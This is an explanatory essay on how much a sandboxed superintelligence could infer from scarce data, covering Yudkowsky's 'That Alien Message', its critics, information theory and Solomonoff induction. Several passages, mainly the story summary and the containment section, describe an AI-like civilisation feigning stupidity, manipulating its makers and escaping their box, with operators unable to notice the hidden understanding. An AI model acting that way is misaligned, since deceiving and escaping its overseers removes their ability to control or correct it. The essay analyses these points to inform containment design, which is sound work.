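# How much a confined superintelligence could infer about the outside world

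## The claim that a confined mind could work out the world

Since at least 2008, writers on artificial intelligence have argued over how much a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task, could learn about the world from very little data. In these arguments, its makers run it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what a program can observe and affect, and give it only a few images, say, or a short video. Some writers hold that it could infer the laws of physics from this data, and eventually the character of the people who built the sandbox and the people watching it. Others reply that no amount of thought can extract information that the data do not contain.

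### A message in the stars

Much of the dispute goes back to *That Alien Message*, a short story that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, published online in May 2008. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on the present scale and one person in a thousand is as able as Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, with a single star growing brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256 every 1.005 seconds. The changes are timed so that only observers on Earth see them at regular intervals. Each change encodes one binary digit. The flickering stops after about a month and a half and 4,194,304 digits, and the leading theories treat the digits as a grid of 512 by 256 cells.

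Some physicists think the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Others think it is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step according to a fixed rule. A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 digits are enough to show that it fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and none of the leading automata. Physicists then write equations of motion. They have to make major revisions after the third grid, the first to carry information about acceleration, but the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as they expect.

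Over thousands of years, further frames show tentacled creatures moving objects about and making signs. Humanity concludes that the creatures are trying to teach it the word "rock", that they are not very bright, and that the human universe is probably a simulation on their computer. Human psychologists model the creatures' minds and plan how to persuade them to open the box. When the creatures finally explain how to signal back, the humans pretend to be stupid, gain access to the alien internet and use it to get their own machines built in the aliens' world. The escape takes three days for the aliens but half a billion years for humanity, which lives far faster. The humans in the story stand for the AI, and the aliens for its makers.

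The story is weak evidence, since the physicists succeed because Yudkowsky decided that they would. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog that published it in 2008, observed that the physicists work from thousands of years of established science as well as from the grids. Another reader, commenting on the script of Arthur Frost's 2024 animated adaptation, objected that they have a whole universe in which to compute and run experiments, while an AI has only the hardware its makers allow it. The story is better read as a vivid statement of a claim, which Yudkowsky also makes outright midway through.

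### What the sentence about the apple asserts

Yudkowsky claims that a Bayesian superintelligence (one that revises its beliefs by the rule of probability set out below) with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time. Yudkowsky says the theory might not be the dominant hypothesis, compared with Newton's older mechanics, but would be "under direct consideration". He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

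So the reasoner has general relativity on its list of live candidates. Yudkowsky does not claim that the frames prove the theory or favour it over Newton's, and he puts no number on "direct consideration". The LessWrong wiki's summary, which *SEQ RERUN: That Alien Message* reprints, claims less still: that a large team of cryptographers and physicists could get to something like Galileo's law of constant acceleration from one or two frames. (Even that sits awkwardly with the story, where acceleration first shows up in the third grid.)

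Critics have usually taken the sentence to mean more. The best-known reply is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal. He reads Yudkowsky as saying that three frames would put Newtonian gravity near the top of the reasoner's ranking, and that a frame of an apple with a frame of grass would give Einstein's theory a decently high likelihood. He admits the sentence could also mean that the AI merely comes up with the equations while playing with mathematics, but he thinks that claim is too weak to matter, since a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations of Newtonian gravity. He cares whether the knowledge gained from the frames "could be used to achieve things".

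There are three claims here, and they need different support:

- The reasoner can write the theory down.
- The frames make the theory more probable than it was before.
- The reasoner can rely on the theory, for instance by staking a plan on it.

Yudkowsky's arguments almost all concern whether a mind could formulate general relativity. He notes that Riemann invented his curved geometries before Einstein used them, and argues that mathematicians who had never seen a solid object drawn on a flat surface would still have invented vector spaces and projections. These arguments are persuasive on that point, but a mind that good at mathematics could formulate general relativity without seeing the apple. Whether the frames make the theory more probable, and whether the mind could then rely on it, are questions about evidence, and answering them takes some simple formal tools.

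### Hypotheses, priors and evidence

A hypothesis, in the sense needed here, is an account of the world definite enough to say how probable each possible observation is. The prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to its hypotheses before seeing the data. The likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses on a given piece of data: it is how much more probable the data are under one than under the other. Bayes's rule, which carries the name of the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, ties these together. In its odds form it reads:

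posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a confined reasoner is unsure whether a clip of falling apples is an animation or a recording, and starts with odds of 1 to 8 in favour of animation, a probability of about 11 per cent. It then notices that every apple has exactly the same blemishes. An animation would show this with probability 0.8, because the animator might reuse one model, and a recording would show it with probability 0.05, because of some quirk of the camera. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.05, or 16, so the odds become 16 to 8, or 2 to 1, and the probability of animation rises to about 67 per cent. If the reasoner next sees that the apples speed up as they fall, and a careful animator would have drawn them that way too, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds remain 2 to 1, however clever the reasoner is.

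Evidence can also be counted in bits. A bit is the information gained by ruling out one of two equally likely possibilities, so twenty bits single out one possibility among about a million, and thirty bits one among about a billion. A likelihood ratio of 16 is four doublings, or four bits. In the example, the reasoner started with odds of three bits against animation, received four bits of evidence for it, and ended with odds of one bit in favour.

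Counting this way shows how much greater intelligence helps when data are scarce. A commenter on Overcoming Bias imagined two rivals who receive the same observation every day. One discards half of the remaining hypotheses each time, and the other discards a quarter. Starting from a billion hypotheses, the better reasoner needs 30 days to get down to one, and the worse reasoner needs 73. (The commenter gave 20 and 49, which are the figures for a million.) This large advantage could decide a contest, but the better reasoner still needs 30 days of observations.

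The same arithmetic applies to the falling apple. Newton's theory and Einstein's predict the same fall to any accuracy a webcam can register, so the likelihood ratio between them is very nearly 1 and the frames barely change their relative odds from the prior. Both theories gain on any hypothesis in which apples hang in the air, so the frames do make general relativity more probable, but they raise the probability of Newton's theory by the same factor. Whether general relativity ends up "under direct consideration" depends almost wholly on how probable the reasoner thought it was at the start.

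Relying on a theory is harder still, and how hard depends on the consequences of a mistake. A reasoner can act on a hypothesis with a one-in-ten chance of being true if it loses nothing when an attempt fails, but it needs much better odds if its overseers would switch it off after one strange action.

### Laws, makers and overseers

Besides physics, a confined AI might try to infer things about its makers, who built the AI and the sandbox, and its overseers, who watch it and decide what happens to it. These may be the same people, but the AI would learn about each role from different evidence. The sandbox's file formats and faults reflect its makers' past choices. An overseer's current thinking leaves no evidence in the sandbox unless the overseer does something that the AI can detect.

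Laws of nature are relatively easy to infer from little data because they are short and universal. They can be stated in a few lines of notation, so a strong mathematician can list many candidates in advance. They also hold everywhere, so a falling apple obeys the same law as a planet, and evidence about the law can come from anything the reasoner happens to see. The numbers in a law, such as the strength of gravity, still need measuring. In Frost's script, the narrator says success also depends on the scientists first assuming that some simple mathematical regularity governs the data.

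Facts about particular people could easily have been otherwise, and the alternatives are about equally simple, so any mind needs some evidence of the answer before it can know them. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives the example of someone who mentions having three siblings, the first male and the second female. No mind could tell from this whether the third is a brother or a sister, though an ordinary person might be able to tell from a page of family photographs. A confined mind would likewise need evidence to know whether an overseer reads the logs on Sundays.

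General facts about the makers as a kind of creature fall between the two, and the argument about them is less one-sided. One of the 2008 commenters doubted that an AI could deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock, because any number of alien species might have sent the same video. In the terms above, the likelihood ratio between one sort of sender and another would be close to 1. Another commenter answered that the video would still contain hints that distinguished humans from aliens. The first agreed, but replied that a great variety of minds could evolve even among oxygen-breathing creatures with three-colour vision on a planet of known size, so such hints "radically underdetermine manipulation strategies". He seems to be right, because ruling out most conceivable senders would be real progress but would still leave the AI far from knowing what would persuade the person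 at the keyboard.

Yudkowsky's story reflects this difference more than its critics allow, at least in its order of events. The physicists have a good theory of the aliens' physics after a handful of grids. The psychologists start work only after millennia of frames in which the aliens appear, and the humans finish learning about alien psychology in conversation. The story overreaches in its biology. Humanity makes a strong case from the clumsiness of the lessons that the aliens evolved asexually, with occasional exchanges of genetic material and brain content. The reader who objected to Frost's version thought this ridiculous, since there are too many ways a creature that touches rocks might reproduce.

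### The case that thinking cannot replace observation

The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the error he sees in such stories "thinkism", which he defines in The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy* as the belief that "problems can be solved by greater intelligence alone". In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), published four months after Yudkowsky's story, he attacked the idea that an AI smarter than humans would solve the great scientific problems within days of its arrival. He argues that no amount of thought will reveal how cells age, because nobody has the data, and the experiments needed to collect them can go no faster than living tissue. He also holds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly was writing about the pace of science, and he expected a superhuman AI to speed it up considerably.

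According to titotal, the problem with the apple example is the kind of observation as much as the amount. Deductions need observations "fit for purpose", on the right scale and with other influences removed, and he thinks a casual video will almost never meet those conditions by accident. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* describes two limits. The data limit what anyone could infer, and a real reasoner will fall well short of that limit because many answers the data determine would take an impossible amount of computing to extract.

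People who expect a lot from AI can also hold this position. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to compress decades of biology into years, but he lists the need for data among the things that limit intelligence. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few results to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by building a bigger accelerator sooner. His optimism rests on AI that designs and runs experiments. A sandbox prevents this, so Kelly's and Amodei's arguments apply more strongly to a confined AI than to the unconfined AIs they had in mind.

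Yudkowsky accepts that the available data limit what a mind can infer, but he thinks that limit lies far beyond anything human scientists have approached. According to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an attack on the book he and Nate Soares published in 2025, they also concede that sophisticated prediction sometimes needs real-world experiments. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much ordinary data reveal and how much a reasoner can bring to them.

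### What hangs on it for containment

Some early plans for controlling a superintelligence relied on informational containment, which means keeping an AI safe by limiting what it can learn about the world outside its sandbox. An AI that has never heard of networks, laboratories or human vanity has little to plan with. But if it can work out such things from a few observations, it only appears ignorant, and its operators may have no way of noticing. In Yudkowsky's story, the aliens are still teaching a civilisation the word "rock", unaware that it has already deduced most of their physics.

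Which facts the AI can reconstruct matters as much as how many. The humans in the story escape by using what they learn about the aliens' psychology and network protocols through contact with them. Alien physics becomes useful later, when the humans design machines for the outside world. A plan that tried to hide the laws of nature from the AI but let it chat freely with its overseers would be protecting the less dangerous information.

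The dispute concerns only systems that their makers mean to keep ignorant. The Overcoming Bias commenter who noted how much established science the story's physicists can draw on also pointed out that a system with even read-only access to the internet has no need to puzzle over webcam frames, because it can look up humanity's accumulated knowledge. Makers who want to keep a system ignorant need to know what it could learn from each image, file or reply from an overseer.

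## How many bits an observation can supply

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, limits how much anyone can learn from an image, a file or a reply. The limit depends on how the data relate to the world, so a schoolchild and a superintelligence face the same limit and differ only in how close they come to it.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is before anyone observes it. If a quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

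H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

where the sum runs over all the possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, because its result is hardly ever a surprise. A quantity with N equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ N, the most that N values allow. Entropy also determines how far a record will compress: as Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain, the best code for the outcomes of X uses on average at least H(X) binary digits and at most one more.

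Let W stand for whatever a confined AI wants to know about the outside world, and O for the data it receives. H(W|O) is the uncertainty about W that remains, on average, once the AI has seen O. The mutual information between them is the amount by which the uncertainty falls:

I(W;O) = H(W) − H(W|O)

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(O) − H(O|W). Since H(O|W) cannot be negative, the data provide at most H(O) bits about the world. H(O) is at most the number of binary digits in the data, because n digits can take only 2ⁿ values.

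Data usually reveal far less than that, because much of their entropy, often most of it, is H(O|W), the uncertainty about the data that would remain for someone who already knew W. Suppose the AI wants to know whether it is day or night outside, thinks both equally likely, and receives one binary digit from a light sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time. The digit has an entropy of 1 bit, but 0.47 bits of that come from the sensor's errors, which leaves 0.53 bits of information about whether it is day or night.

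Mutual information is an average, and a particular observation can leave the AI less certain than before. An AI that is 99 per cent sure nobody reads its output might receive a reply that lowers its confidence to 50 per cent. Its uncertainty rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit, although its new estimate is better informed. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that such cases, where the information gained is negative, clash with the everyday idea of information.

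### What thinking can and cannot add

Suppose the AI works on O for as long as it likes and reaches a conclusion A. If nothing else arrives from outside in the meantime, then

I(W;A) ≤ I(W;O)

This is the data-processing inequality. Suppose the AI receives eight binary digits, which can take 256 forms. If two different worlds would have sent the same eight digits, the AI does the same calculation in both and reaches the same conclusion, so it cannot tell them apart. A random number generator does not help, because its output is unrelated to W.

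The same holds for every stage between the world and the answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) traces information from the full situation to the part a model receives, then to the model's internal representation and its final answer. Each step can lose information about the truth, and none can add any. A more capable AI can reduce the losses that occur after the data reach it, but it cannot recover information the camera didn't capture.

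The computer scientist Leonid Levin proved a version of the inequality for single strings of digits, which Grünwald and Vitányi also present. This version applies to a confined AI that receives one particular file from one particular world, whereas the original concerns averages over many possible worlds. It uses description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a string. The information one string carries about another is the number of bits by which having the first shortens the description of the second. No fixed program can increase that amount by more than a constant. Random guessing can, but according to *Algorithmic Statistics*, the probability of gaining d bits this way is at most about 2⁻ᵈ, up to a constant factor. An AI that guesses twenty unknown binary digits gets them all right about one time in a million, and it cannot tell whether it has done so without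 a further observation.

For these results to apply, O has to include everything that reaches the AI. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) counts background information as input as well as observations, so an AI's training data and its own source code belong in O. So does anything it can detect incidentally. In *That Alien Message*, some research groups ignore the pattern of bright and dim and look for regularities in the positions of the flickering stars and the exact timing of the changes. Operators who count only the files they give the AI may underestimate what it has received.

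Computation can accomplish a great deal within the ceiling. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, but finding them may take impractically long. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity accounts for a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had noticed more than half a century earlier. The evidence was already in their records, and he supplied the theory and the calculation. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors* argues that two learners under the same ceiling can still differ greatly in the structure they find with limited resources.

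Coming up with a theorem or hypothesis is therefore a different kind of gain. The data-processing inequality describes an ideal reasoner that has already listed every hypothesis and worked out every consequence. That reasoner would gain nothing from a proof, because it never doubted the theorem. A real reasoner does gain, and when it thinks of a hypothesis it had overlooked, evidence it already had may sharply change its opinions about the world without any new data. If none of its evidence bears on the new hypothesis, it has no more reason than before to think the hypothesis true.

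Experiments with language models suggest that longer reasoning does little to make up for missing data. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 models hard factual questions, allowed them no outside sources, and varied how long they reasoned. Most models showed little or no consistent gain from reasoning longer. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as much reasoning with almost no change in accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 models improved by over 6 per cent on one set of questions when their allowance rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), because the smaller allowance had cut their reasoning short. Doubling the allowance to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

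Longer reasoning could also make a model more confident without making it more accurate. In one case, gpt-oss-20b proposed 2005 as the year of an award, then invented supporting details, and ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong date. A perfect Bayesian would not make this mistake, because its confidence would depend only on its prior and the evidence.

Zhao and colleagues then tested GPT-5-mini on questions that call for hard-to-find information. With a search tool, its accuracy rose from 41.2 to 53.0 per cent as it reasoned for longer. Without the tool, accuracy did not change when the model used nearly twenty times as many reasoning tokens, and wrong answers rose by over 10 per cent. They say that a model with search has enough information and needs more computation to use it. That seems generous, because each search also brings in new documents, so the experiment is better evidence that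 searching helps than that longer reasoning does.

### How many bits an answer needs

Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, turns a shortage of information into a minimum rate of error. For M equally likely candidates, Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give it in a form that, with information measured in bits, reads:

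probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

Here I is the mutual information between the truth and the data. The extra 1 accounts for learning whether a guess is right, which takes at most one bit. If the guess is wrong, removing the remaining doubt requires learning which of the other candidates is true.

Suppose an AI knows that one of a million people built its sandbox and considers them all equally likely. Identifying the builder takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits. If the data carry 8 bits about the builder's identity, then by Fano's inequality any guesser, however intelligent, is wrong at least 1 − (8 + 1)/19.9, or about 55 per cent, of the time.

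A success rate of up to 45 per cent is possible because the 8 bits are an average. A log file that contains the builder's name on two days out of five and nothing useful on the others leaks about 8 bits on average, but an AI that reads it on the right day knows the name for certain. If the data instead consist of exactly eight binary digits, the AI can receive only 256 different messages and give at most 256 different answers, so it is right at most 256 times in a million.

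For this reason *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) treats mutual information as a poor measure of leakage when an adversary sees only one or a few outputs. It describes an alternative that measures how much the output raises the adversary's chance of guessing the secret. Makers worried about a single disastrous leak should care more about that chance than about the average number of bits leaked.

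A rough answer takes far fewer bits than an exact one. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of Fano's inequality for cases where a guess only has to be close. If the million people fall into a thousand groups of a thousand, and the AI needs only to name the right group, the minimum error rate with the same 8 bits falls from 55 per cent to about 10. An AI could therefore learn what sort of people its makers are long before it could identify them individually.

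Being confident in an answer takes extra evidence. In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky considers a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets. Each black box in his example always beeps for the winning ticket and beeps for one losing ticket in four, so each beep supplies two bits of evidence. It takes 28 bits to raise the odds that a ticket is the winner to 2 to 1, and 34 bits to bring the chance of a mistake below 1 per cent. The first ticket to pass ten boxes is almost certainly a loser, since more than a hundred losing tickets would pass the same test.

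Yet a very short message can supply this much evidence. Mark Xu notes in *strong evidence is common* that people believe him when he tells them his name. The odds that a given stranger has that name are at best about one in a million, but after hearing it, his listeners would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that it is his, so two words have given them about 24 bits. They learn this much because they already know that people usually give their real names. A reasoner without that background would learn much less.

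### The limits Yudkowsky grants

Yudkowsky states three ceilings of his own in *That Alien Message*.

On average, one more bit of data can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that every hypothesis predicts the next digit with certainty, and that those predicting a 1 have a total probability of p. A 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates 1 − p of the total, while a 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The average loss is therefore 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. A very surprising digit can eliminate much more. If p is 0.001, a 1 eliminates 99.9 per cent of the probability, but it arrives only once in a thousand times, so the average loss is about 0.2 per cent.

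He also accepts that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated "across the probable worlds you imagine". But data that are useless alone may be useful in combination. A digit of a well-encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no information about the original text, but an eavesdropper who also has the key may be able to use that digit to work out a letter.

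He replies that people who cite these ceilings assume a limit must be modest. A supernova's power is finite too, he says, but a flame-retardant suit will not protect anyone from it. He thinks the civilisation in his story, for all its discoveries, falls far short of what a reasoner could achieve if it could test every computable hypothesis against the data (an ideal called Solomonoff induction, which the next section explains).

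He is clearly right about the quantity of data. A single 640-by-480 webcam picture with 24 bits per pixel contains over seven million bits, hundreds of thousands of times the 19.9 bits needed to single out one person in a million. If a superintelligence fails to learn something from such a picture, it will almost never be because the file is too small.

### Raw bits and relevant bits

The physicist titotal objects that focusing on the ultimate limit obscures how correlated real data are and how little of them may bear on a given question. He compares a 400-megapixel camera with the crude camera made for the Game Boy, a handheld games console. In a pitch-black room with the lens cap on, the better camera reveals hardly any more than the worse one, though its file might hold nearly ten billion digits. If the picture is perfectly black, the file compresses to almost nothing. If the picture is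 full of electronic noise, the file has high entropy and hardly compresses, but the noise only provides information about the camera, not the room.

The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov illustrated the same distinction with a map, in a passage that Grünwald and Vitányi quote. A map conveys a lot about a region, but the fine structure of its paper and ink has no relation to the fine structure of the ground.

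Relevant data can also be redundant. titotal asks what frame 21 adds once an AI has established from 20 frames that an apple falls with constant acceleration, and what frame 2,001 adds to the first 2,000. Simple models suggest very little. A second light sensor whose errors are independent of the first raises the AI's information about day and night from 0.53 bits to 0.74, while a copy of the first reading adds nothing. If each frame of the apple were a fresh, equally noisy measurement of the same acceleration, frame 21 would add about 0.035 bits and frame 2,001 about 0.0004. Real frames would add less, since they share the same lens, lighting and errors. One commenter on Overcoming Bias made the general point that Yudkowsky's argument treats pieces of information as independent.

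Yudkowsky's story illustrates the difference between raw and relevant bits. The first grid contains 4,194,304 binary digits, in groups of 32. Analysts see within the first 96 digits that the message is redundant, since the second group differs from the first in only seven places. If each group copied the previous one with random changes at that rate, compression would reduce the grid to about 3.2 million digits. The other patterns the analysts discover would reduce it much further.

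Much of what remains describes how particular objects happen to be arranged, which is of limited use for finding physical laws. Occasionally, the scientists show a group of gifted students only the first 32 rows of the grid, an eighth of the message, and the students arrive at the same leading models as everyone else. The other seven-eighths were almost unnecessary for finding those models, though useful for testing them.

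The returns then fall much as titotal would expect. Just 128 digits of the second grid decide between the leading theories, because their predictions were very different. The fourth grid adds little. The next three match the physicists' predictions and add almost nothing about the laws, though they contain about 12.6 million digits if they are as large as the first. An Overcoming Bias reader thought this spoiled the moral, since humanity learns the alien physics in a few frames and then learns little more than how to say "rock" from the next hundred thousand. He was right about the physics, but the psychologists needed those later frames, so the value of a frame depends on the question being asked.

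Yudkowsky and titotal are to some extent talking about different quantities. Yudkowsky's supernova example concerns H(O), the total information in the data, while titotal's lens cap example concerns I(W;O), the part that bears on a particular question. Whether a confined AI could discover a given fact depends on the second quantity, which varies with the fact as well as the data. The 2008 commenter with the video of a falling rock recognized this when he blamed "uncorrelation" and not "information bounds".

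### When the data cannot decide

A fact is identifiable if the available data could settle it, given enough of them. A single observation that two hypotheses predict equally well leaves the odds between them unchanged, as with the careful animator's apples. If the hypotheses give the same probability to everything that the AI could ever receive, its odds between them will never move, however much data arrive and however long it computes. (An AI that has not yet worked out what the hypotheses predict may change its mind as it does so, but once the sums are done they cancel.)

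A pupil who is asked for the square of 2 and answers 4 may understand squaring, or may think that squaring a number means doubling it. Both ideas produce the same answer, so a teacher cannot tell which one the pupil holds by thinking harder about the 4. Asking for the square of 3 would distinguish them, since one idea gives 9 and the other 6. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), a paper on using AI to diagnose such misconceptions, proves that if a language model reasons from a pupil's answer alone, its chain of thought adds no information about the misconception beyond what the question and answer contain. The pupil's written working, past record or answer to a new question can add some.

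A confined AI may face the same difficulty with the world outside. titotal observes that a film of apples falling with constant acceleration would look the same if the camera were aboard a steadily accelerating spaceship. A view out of a window would show whether the camera was on a planet or a spaceship, but the film might never include one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a positivist view on which two theories that give the same probability to all possible evidence are really one theory in different words. That view does not apply here, because a sandbox admits only a small part of the possible evidence, and the rest could distinguish the planet from the spaceship. The difference would matter to an AI making plans for the outside.

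In practice, near-ties between hypotheses may be more common than exact ties. If each frame favours the true hypothesis by a millionth of a bit on average, and the frames are independent, accumulating ten bits takes about ten million frames, even for a superintelligence. It could still prefer one hypothesis from the start, perhaps for its simplicity, but that preference would come from its prior rather than from its observations.

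## What the reasoner assumes before it sees anything

Yudkowsky's claim about general relativity depends on a preference of that kind. The frames of the falling apple don't change the odds between Newton's theory and Einstein's, so only the prior can favor one over the other.

Yudkowsky needs a prior that any sufficiently good reasoner would have grounds to adopt, and the usual Bayesian account does not supply one. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a widespread view on which rationality requires beliefs to fit together and to change by Bayes's rule, but leaves the starting beliefs open. A prior then expresses assumptions that will serve a reasoner well in some circumstances and badly in others. On this view, nobody can say what a superintelligence would infer from three frames without knowing what it already believed. The usual candidate for the prior Yudkowsky needs is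 one that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

### Every program, weighted by its length

Solomonoff induction treats a hypothesis as a computer program that prints digits. The reasoner begins with every program that some chosen general-purpose computer can run, and gives a program of n binary digits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra digit halves the weight. Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, explains the weights by imagining that someone feeds the computer coin flips instead of a written program. The chance that the first n flips spell out one particular program is 2⁻ⁿ. (No program may be the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.)

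When data arrive, the reasoner discards every program whose output contradicts them. To predict the next digit, it compares the total weight of the surviving programs that print a 1 next with the total weight of those that print a 0.

Suppose only three programs exist. Program A prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever and takes 10 digits to write. Program B does the same for eight digits, then prints only 1s, and takes 13. Program C prints only 0s and takes 8. Before any data arrive, C has four times the weight of A, and A has eight times the weight of B. The data then begin 01010101. The second digit rules out C, but A and B both fit all eight digits, so A still has eight times the weight of B. The reasoner therefore gives a probability of 8/9 to the next digit being 0. If it is 0, B is ruled out too.

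Short programs get most of the weight, so the method favours hypotheses with short descriptions, as Occam's razor recommends. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives an example: after a long sequence of only 1s, the predicted probability of another 1 approaches certainty. A program that prints a million 1s and then the text of *Hamlet* would match the first million digits, but it has to contain the play in some form, so its weight is minute. Random processes need no separate theory, because Hutter's paper shows that weighing probabilistic processes by their description lengths gives the same prior, up to a constant factor.

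### What the method guarantees

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the errors of this method have a finite total. Let μ be the process that really generates the digits and K(μ) its description length. At each step, take the probability that the method gives to a 1, subtract the probability that μ gives to a 1, and square the difference. However long the sequence runs,

expected total of the squared differences ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

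The proof relies on the true process's starting weight, which is 2 to the power −K(μ). Because of this weight, the method gives any data at least that fraction of the probability the true process gives them. Sterkenburg expresses this in terms of surprise, where a digit to which a forecaster gave probability p adds log₂(1/p) bits. On any sequence, the method's total surprise exceeds that of the true process by at most K(μ) bits. Each unit of squared error adds at least 2/ln 2, or about 2.9, bits to this excess on average, so the total squared error is on average at most about K(μ)/2.9.

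If the true process takes 10,000 bits to describe, the squared errors add up to at most about 3,470. The reasoner could be completely wrong about at most about 3,470 digits, and in that case it would be right about all the others, however many there were. If the same total were spread evenly over the seven million digits of one uncompressed webcam picture, the typical error would be about two percentage points per digit.

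The theorem limits prediction errors, but a reasoner can predict perfectly without finding the true theory. One that saw only falling apples could predict their motion well without determining whether Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity is right. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, notes that for every theory one can construct another that agrees with it about the whole past but disagrees about some future date.

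The theorem does not limit when the errors occur. An AI that has watched apples for a year may have made very few of the errors the bound allows, and it could make many of the rest when its makers first show it the view from a window. Plans for the outside world depend on untested predictions like these. The theorem also assumes that some program could generate the data. Sterkenburg thinks this assumption is hard to evaluate, since nobody knows whether nature is computable.

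### How much physics costs to write down

Much of the confidence in the strong claim comes from comparing the size of physical theories with the size of the available data. One reader replying to titotal's essay about the apple guessed that general relativity, or a quantum field theory (the kind of theory physicists use for particles and the forces other than gravity), would take less than a kilobyte to specify. Images can supply a couple of megabytes, which the reader thought would be more than enough for an ideal reasoner. Another participant in these arguments put general relativity at a few thousand bits of Python code, and a simulation of it at under 500 lines. Those two figures are consistent only if the program is much shorter than 500 lines, because 500 ordinary lines hold roughly 100,000 bits.

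Hutter gives a more careful estimate for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity. The equations and their twenty or so constants take about a page, the definitions of the symbols a second, and the underlying mathematics a third. He allows about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, for a program that would simulate the universe from them, and conjectures that the shortest possible program might be a tenth as long. He calls this a rule-of-thumb guess, and admits that the combined axioms are probably inconsistent and that the theory does not predict how random events turn out.

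On any of these figures, the laws of physics take far fewer bits to write down than a picture does. The seven-million-bit webcam picture could hold Hutter's ten pages 46 times. But to overcome a 16,000-bit handicap, a theory needs about 16,000 bits of evidence that favour it over shorter rivals, and the bits that record the blemishes on an apple don't favour Einstein's theory over Newton's.

### Cameras, planets and apples

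A program that uses the laws of physics to generate webcam pictures also needs bridge rules, which specify how the state of the world turns into the data the reasoner receives. The length of these rules counts against the hypothesis as much as the length of the laws does.

Hutter illustrates why with a very short program that prints the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, joined into one endless string. Every finite string of digits occurs somewhere in it, including a complete digital film of our universe. In a sense the program is a theory of everything, but to predict anything with it you must know where in the string to look, and specifying that position takes about as many digits as the film itself. He therefore judges a theory by its own length plus the length of a description of the observer. If the observer is a video camera, the description covers its position, its orientation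 and what it can perceive.

A critic of the under-a-kilobyte estimate argued that the bridge rules would take far more bits to specify than the laws. To arrive at Newtonian gravity from a photograph, a reasoner has to suppose that a camera is taking a picture on a roughly Earth-sized planet with apples. The critic was discussing AIXI, Hutter's design for an ideal agent, which uses a prior like Solomonoff's to choose its actions. AIXI penalises every bit equally, so the critic expected it to prefer hypotheses with more complicated laws and simpler bridge rules. For instance, a world made only of a grid of coloured cells would need complicated laws to make a red patch behave like an apple, but no camera.

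The estimate's author replied that the reasoner might need a hundred or a thousand items about as complex as Newtonian physics, which could fit into a few megabytes. General relativity, quantum field theory and a megabyte of bridge rules seemed plausible. For a video of an apple falling in a forest, the same reader thought a gigabyte of data might be enough and would have been surprised if it took a terabyte.

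This reply leaves little of the original comparison. A megabyte is a thousand times a kilobyte, so nearly everything the reasoner has to learn would concern cameras and forests. Solomonoff's theorem also guarantees much less. If the true process takes a megabyte, or eight million bits, the bound on the total squared error is about 2.8 million. A forecaster who gave every digit of a seven-million-digit picture a probability of 50 per cent would have a total of at most 1.8 million, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the first picture. Over a gigabyte, the same bound limits the typical error to about two percentage points, which makes the reader's guess of a gigabyte look reasonable.

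For an ideal reasoner, the bridge rules may be much shorter than either side supposed. Hutter observes that everything else in the world, chemistry included, emerges from the basic laws. A program that simulates the universe will therefore produce the camera and the apple without a separate description of either, and has to specify only where to look. He estimates that it takes 75 bits to pick out the Sun among all the stars there have ever been, 3 to pick out the Earth among the planets, and 33 to pick out one person among seven billion, or 111 bits in all. A rule for reading a file out of a camera's atoms would add to this, and the outcomes of chance events might add much more. Hutter lists random noise among the things a complete theory has to specify but leaves it out of these figures, and the readers arguing about the apple did not estimate it either.

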